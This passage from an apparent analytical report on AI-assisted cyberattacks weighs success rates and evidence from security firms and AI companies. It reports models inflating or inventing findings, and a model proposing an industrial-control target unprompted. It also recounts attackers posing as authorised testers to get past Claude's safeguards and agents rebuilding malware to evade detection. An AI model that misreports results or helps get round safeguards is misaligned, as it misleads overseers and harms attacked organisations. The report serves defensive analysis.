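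The conclusion is the same when measured in money. If a captured server is worth $10 to a criminal, an attempt with a 0.18% chance of success is worth about 1.8 cents. An automated attempt can easily cost less than that, while two minutes of a skilled person's time costs far more.

Running an AI agent on every machine could also be too expensive. If the agent used five cents' worth of computing for each attempt, a break-in would cost about $27, almost three times what the server was worth. An attacker would spend much less by having a model write or adapt a script once and letting an ordinary program run it thousands of times. UAT-10147 did much of its scanning roughly this way, with AI-made scripts and conventional scanning tools. Agents make more sense when each target is valuable, which may help explain why the platform in Case A checked only 19 identifiable organisations.

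The 48 machines with confirmed command execution are about one in 14,000 of the 656,857 systems on the group's target lists. The group's success rate was higher than this if it never attacked some of those systems. The 0.18% rate does not apply to the full lists because most of the systems on them presumably did not run CyberPanel.

A criminal who wants web servers for search engine fraud can accept such odds because almost any server will do, but for a spy who needs one ministry's email, breaking into 24 unrelated websites doesn't make up for failing to get it.

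### What the group could have done without AI

Talos's data cannot show how many of these machines the group would have captured without AI. Scanning took little effort long before language models, and others had already published attack code for the flaws. For the cPanel attack, the group used AI to modify a public exploit. The original might have worked on the same 19 machines, perhaps after a programmer spent a few hours adjusting it.

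AI's most likely contribution was to let the group prepare attacks on more products. If the group could have prepared all three successful attacks without AI, then AI added none of the 48 confirmed machines. If the group would otherwise have had time only for the CyberPanel attack, AI accounts for the other 24. The logs are consistent with both possibilities. AI may also have led the group to spend time on attacks that rarely worked, such as the sweep for WordPress plug-ins.

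Comparing the group's results before and after it adopted AI would help, but it would not settle whether AI caused any improvement. New flaws become public all the time, and if a serious one appeared just after the group adopted AI, that flaw could explain all of the improvement. A better comparison would follow similar groups attacking the same software in the same weeks, some with AI and some without, but nobody has published one.

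### How the findings compare with Trend Micro's

Talos's study and JPCERT/CC's investigation support Trend Micro's view that AI helps attackers search more widely for old weaknesses. UAT-10147's confirmed successes came from flaws that had available fixes, and JPCERT/CC saw attackers using AI to scan for known flaws. ThreatRoundup's headline, that AI scales attacks and not success, is right about the success rate but could mislead readers about the number of victims, which grows as attackers try more machines.

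Talos gives more evidence than Trend Micro of what attackers achieved. The published accounts of Case A contain no confirmed break-in, whereas UAT-10147 used an AI tool to exploit a real website and an AI-modified exploit to get into hosting servers. UAT-10147's logs also include failures, which are missing from most accounts of AI-driven attacks. A reader who knew only about the 24 captured CyberPanel machines might think the attack nearly always worked.

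This low success rate may not hold for every attack that uses AI. VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* describes an operator who used AI agents for 66 operations against governments and industry in Asia in 16 days and reached 48 systems. The figures are VULONE's own, and it sells security services. They don't give a success rate comparable to Talos's, because one operation may involve many systems.

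Even so, the operator's 66 operations reached about as many systems as UAT-10147 is known to have run commands on after scanning hundreds of thousands. An attacker can use AI to try a known flaw on every machine that might have it, or to work on a few chosen organisations for longer. Installing updates promptly is a strong defence against mass scanning, because an attacker who finds a machine patched moves on to another. An organisation that an attacker has chosen also has to expect repeated attempts by different routes, like those made on the Vietnamese government server.

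## Evidence from AI conversations and AI companies' own records

The published accounts of Cases A, B and C mention no conversations between the attackers and AI models. Such conversations are the best evidence of what the attacker and the model each did in an attack, because they record each request and the model's answer or refusal.

Researchers can find transcripts of AI conversations when attackers leave them on an exposed server, as bandcampro did. AI companies also keep records of how customers use their models, and a few publish accounts of the hackers they have banned. Company records can cover attackers whom researchers would otherwise miss because they secured their own servers.

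But an AI company sees only the use of its own models. If an attacker plans with one company's model and writes tools with another's, each company sees only part of the activity. An attacker who runs a downloaded model on their own machine may leave no record with any company. Many services publish nothing about misuse. Outsiders know about DeepSeek's part in the attacks on South Korean banks, for example, only from the attacker's files. Sasaki, in his May paper for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, argues that AI companies' own safeguards are not enough to stop misuse, because attackers may find new ways around them, turn to powerful new services with weak safeguards, or use AI that they or the states behind them have developed. Attackers who switched to other AI would also disappear from the records of the companies that do report misuse.

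### GTG-1002, the espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the best-known account based on a company's records. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an operation against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The attackers posed as authorised testers and ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, inside a harness they had built.

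Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and gave approval at three main points: before the agents moved from reconnaissance to exploitation, used stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and decided which data to take.

Between these points, Claude could work for hours. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a weakness, preparing an exploit and using it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, it spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

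If the shorter jobs had the shorter reviews, the operator's share of the time in these examples was only about 3 to 5%. Anthropic estimated that people contributed more to the campaign as a whole, 10 to 20% of the effort, partly because they also had to set it up. It based the estimate on the speed, number and pattern of requests, but did not publish the calculation. Bandcampro's share of the work, 11%, falls in the same range, although Bandcampro was running a small botnet and GTG-1002 was spying on governments. The percentage is therefore a poor guide to how serious an attack is.

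Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check every result, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Sasaki considers the automation inside the victims' networks the most important part of the case. Attackers had long automated the search for a way in, because many organisations use the same equipment. Internal networks differ between organisations, so exploring them used to require experienced people, and a shortage of them limited how many advanced attacks a group could run.

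### Outside criticism of the GTG-1002 report

Many security researchers were unconvinced. Daniel Card called the report "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, and a consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* described it as "90% Flex 10% Value". The heise online article also says Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as internet addresses or files, that other organisations can look for in their own systems.

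This criticism is fair. Without indicators, defenders could not check whether the same attackers had attacked them, and readers had to take the figure of 80 to 90% on trust. Anthropic also has a commercial interest. Its account of Claude doing the work of a team of hackers is a warning, but it also advertises the model, and Anthropic recommends AI for defence in the same report.

Other critics doubted that the technology could do what Anthropic described. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* summarises their view that agents could not yet carry out multi-step tasks without human input and were little better at automating attacks than decades-old hacking tools. Later evidence, such as Kaspersky's account of a CyberStrikeAI agent mapping a network and spreading through it, has made the first claim out of date.

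The critics were right that the attackers' tools were familiar. Anthropic itself reported that GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on open-source penetration testing tools, and that the group's own programming mostly connected those tools to the model. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Toby Murray argued that even people who thought AI-enabled hacking was "lame" would be foolish to assume it would stay that way.

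### What AI companies reported in 2026

Google's February 2026 report on the misuse of its Gemini models described more modest uses. According to Sasaki's summary, groups linked to China, Iran and North Korea used Gemini to research targets, make deceptive messages more convincing and develop tools. He judged that AI still played a supporting role in these attacks. In May, Google published another report on attackers who used AI to exploit vulnerabilities and gain initial access.

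Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, AI carried out or coordinated the attack. Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases, so they may not be typical of Claude misuse. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its most capable models, Fable and Mythos.

Some attackers used Claude as a programming assistant, while others had AI agents carry out parts of their operations. A Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 used agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild the malware until they no longer did. A person still chose each target when Claude ran commands on victims' networks. In a criminal operation by suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets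 of login tokens from over 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours.

Some attackers had also found ways to deal with false claims of success. One group told its agents to provide evidence for suspected flaws, and another retested its agents' findings to see whether the access worked. A third used several AI models to vet findings. The evidence index that CyberStrikeAI produced in Case A could help its operator in the same way.

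Two cases suggest that AI can help attackers find or exploit unknown flaws, not only poorly secured systems. Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, had AI agents search network equipment for unknown flaws around the clock. One of their workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. A French-speaking political activist used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, and it worked on at least four websites. The specialists who studied Japan's autumn leaks had found no confirmed case of this kind there.

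Anthropic nevertheless concluded that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. The flaws were new examples of known kinds, but installing every update does not protect against them until the makers of the affected products learn of them.

The September report also contains direct evidence that attackers use stolen AI access to run attacks, which the targets in Case B could only suggest. The activist worked entirely on stolen keys for a month. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Another criminal group used a single method against roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. Such theft weakens company records as evidence, because the activity appears under the key's legitimate owner.

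In all these cases, people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and profiting from them. Anthropic describes autonomy and harm as "separate axes" and reports that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. Trend Micro's three cases fit this pattern.

### The attack on Mexican government bodies

The fullest public evidence from conversations concerns a campaign in Mexico. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, found publicly accessible transcripts of an attacker's conversations with Claude. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports Gambit's finding that the attacker stole 150 gigabytes of data from federal, state and city bodies, starting in December 2025. The data included documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so many of these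 records must be duplicates or concern companies or people who have died.

In the transcripts, the attacker posed as an authorised tester but also asked Claude to delete logs. Claude objected that real testers need to document their actions. The attacker eventually got past its safeguards, and Claude ran thousands of commands on government networks, although it still refused some later requests. A researcher who had only the finished scripts would not know about these refusals.

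The attacker also used OpenAI's models. OpenAI said its tools had refused requests that broke its rules, but Gambit said ChatGPT had advised the attacker on moving through networks and on the risk of detection. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, supports the view that OpenAI's models gave some help. Dragos examined more than 350 files from the part of the campaign that targeted Monterrey's water utility. It found that Claude had planned the intrusion and made the tools, while GPT models had processed the collected data and written it up in Spanish, a division of work that neither AI company's records alone would have shown.

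At the utility, Claude identified one server as a gateway to the industrial control systems, although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in them. This is a rare documented case of a model proposing a target, at least within a network the attacker had already entered. Claude then tried many passwords on the gateway, but none worked. Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the control systems, and it has not seen autonomous AI attacks disrupt such systems anywhere.

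Mexican authorities dispute parts of the account. The national electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that attackers had broken into its systems. SC Media reports that the tax authority also dismissed the claim. Gambit had a reason to seek attention, since it published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding. Transcripts can also contain false reports of success, as GTG-1002's operators discovered, so the victims' own logs would be better evidence of what the attacker took.

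Trend Micro has since corroborated the Mexican campaign that Gambit reported. *Vibe Hacking* describes a group Trend Micro calls SHADOW-AETHER-040, which left conversations with Claude on an exposed command-and-control server. Trend Micro compared its evidence with the published details and technical indicators and confirmed that this is the same group, so the two accounts count as one case.

According to the conversations on that server, the group broke into six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. The group kept a folder of notes on each victim so that the agent could resume unfinished work. Trend Micro describes the campaign as one of the first it had seen in which agents carried out attacks from first access to data theft. But it also found that the attackers used the agent mainly as an assistant, interrupting and correcting it when it went off course.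 Both can be true, because an agent can take part in every stage while a person supervises each one.

According to Cybersecurity Dive, Gambit found that the attackers used AI tools for the vast majority of the technical work but broke into several of the organisations manually.

### The separate campaign in Brazil

In April 2026, Trend Micro found a second campaign, SHADOW-AETHER-064, which targeted financial organisations in Brazil. Its methods and tools were very similar to those of SHADOW-AETHER-040, but its files contained Portuguese, while SHADOW-AETHER-040 used Spanish. Trend Micro treats the two as separate groups and does not know whether they are connected.

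Unit 42, the research arm of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, also tracks Mexican and Brazilian activity as two separate clusters, although it found some overlap in the servers they used to relay traffic. Its Brazilian cluster probably includes SHADOW-AETHER-064, because both used an unusual tool named SockTz. Unit 42 found a self-hosted chat page on a server from the Mexican cluster, where the attackers could use models from several companies.

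The evidence about AI is weaker for Brazil than for Mexico. Trend Micro had no AI conversations from Brazil and could not identify the model. It relied on attack scripts that contained descriptions of an agent's reasoning and decisions. These descriptions are stronger evidence than tidy comments, since a person has little reason to record a machine-like chain of decisions in a short script. Unit 42 also pointed to numbered versions of scripts and tools, including nine versions of SockTz that the attackers tried to install within two hours. This suggests trial and error, though people also number versions of scripts they write themselves.

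Trend Micro saw some of these attacks fail because the agent found no route from the first machine to the rest of the network. The organisations in those cases had strong security settings.

### Where these cases fall on Trend Micro's scale

Trend Micro's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) describes attacks at both ends of the scale. The China-aligned group Earth Naga wrote a malicious script by making repeated requests to a model, and left the model's replies in the code as comments. The unidentified attacker whose agent moved through a victim's network by itself was running Claude Code against an organisation in Thailand.

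The labels in this table apply Trend Micro's categories from the Japanese comparison to these cases. Trend Micro has not ranked them itself.

| Operation | Nearest label | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | AI-driven | Agents worked through most stages, with human approval at a few points |
| Token theft by ShinyHunters affiliates | AI-driven | Agents did nearly all the work |
| Attack in Thailand | AI-driven inside the network | No account of how the attackers first got in |
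| SHADOW-AETHER-040, Mexico | Between AI-driven and AI-assisted | The agent ran attacks, but people supervised and corrected it |
| SHADOW-AETHER-064, Brazil | Between AI-driven and AI-assisted, less certain | Scripts suggest an agent, but no conversations are available |
| Earth Naga | Limited AI assistance | A model helped write malware |

Attacks at the top of the scale had already occurred before 2026. Trend Micro's *2025年の標的型攻撃(APT)を総括* calls 2025 the year in which attackers put AI to use in real attacks. Its examples include GTG-1002 and malware from the Russia-linked group Pawn Storm that queried a Qwen model to write some of its instructions during the attack. People chose GTG-1002's targets, and people usually chose the targets in the 2026 cases too.

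The clearest change in 2026 is that more kinds of attackers run attacks like these. Anthropic found that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including criminals and a lone activist. Ready-made attack frameworks helped because attackers no longer had to build their own harness. Some groups also gave AI more autonomy. UAT-10147, for example, progressed from AI-written scripts to a partly autonomous tool.

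But the experienced operator in Case C was still using AI only for tools and scripts in October 2026, almost a year after Anthropic published its account of GTG-1002. The evidence therefore fits growing differences in how much attackers rely on AI better than a general move towards AI-driven attacks. Average reliance may also have risen, but nobody has measured it. Published cases are a poor measure because AI companies and security firms publish the ones they find most striking, and they are looking harder for AI than they were in 2025.
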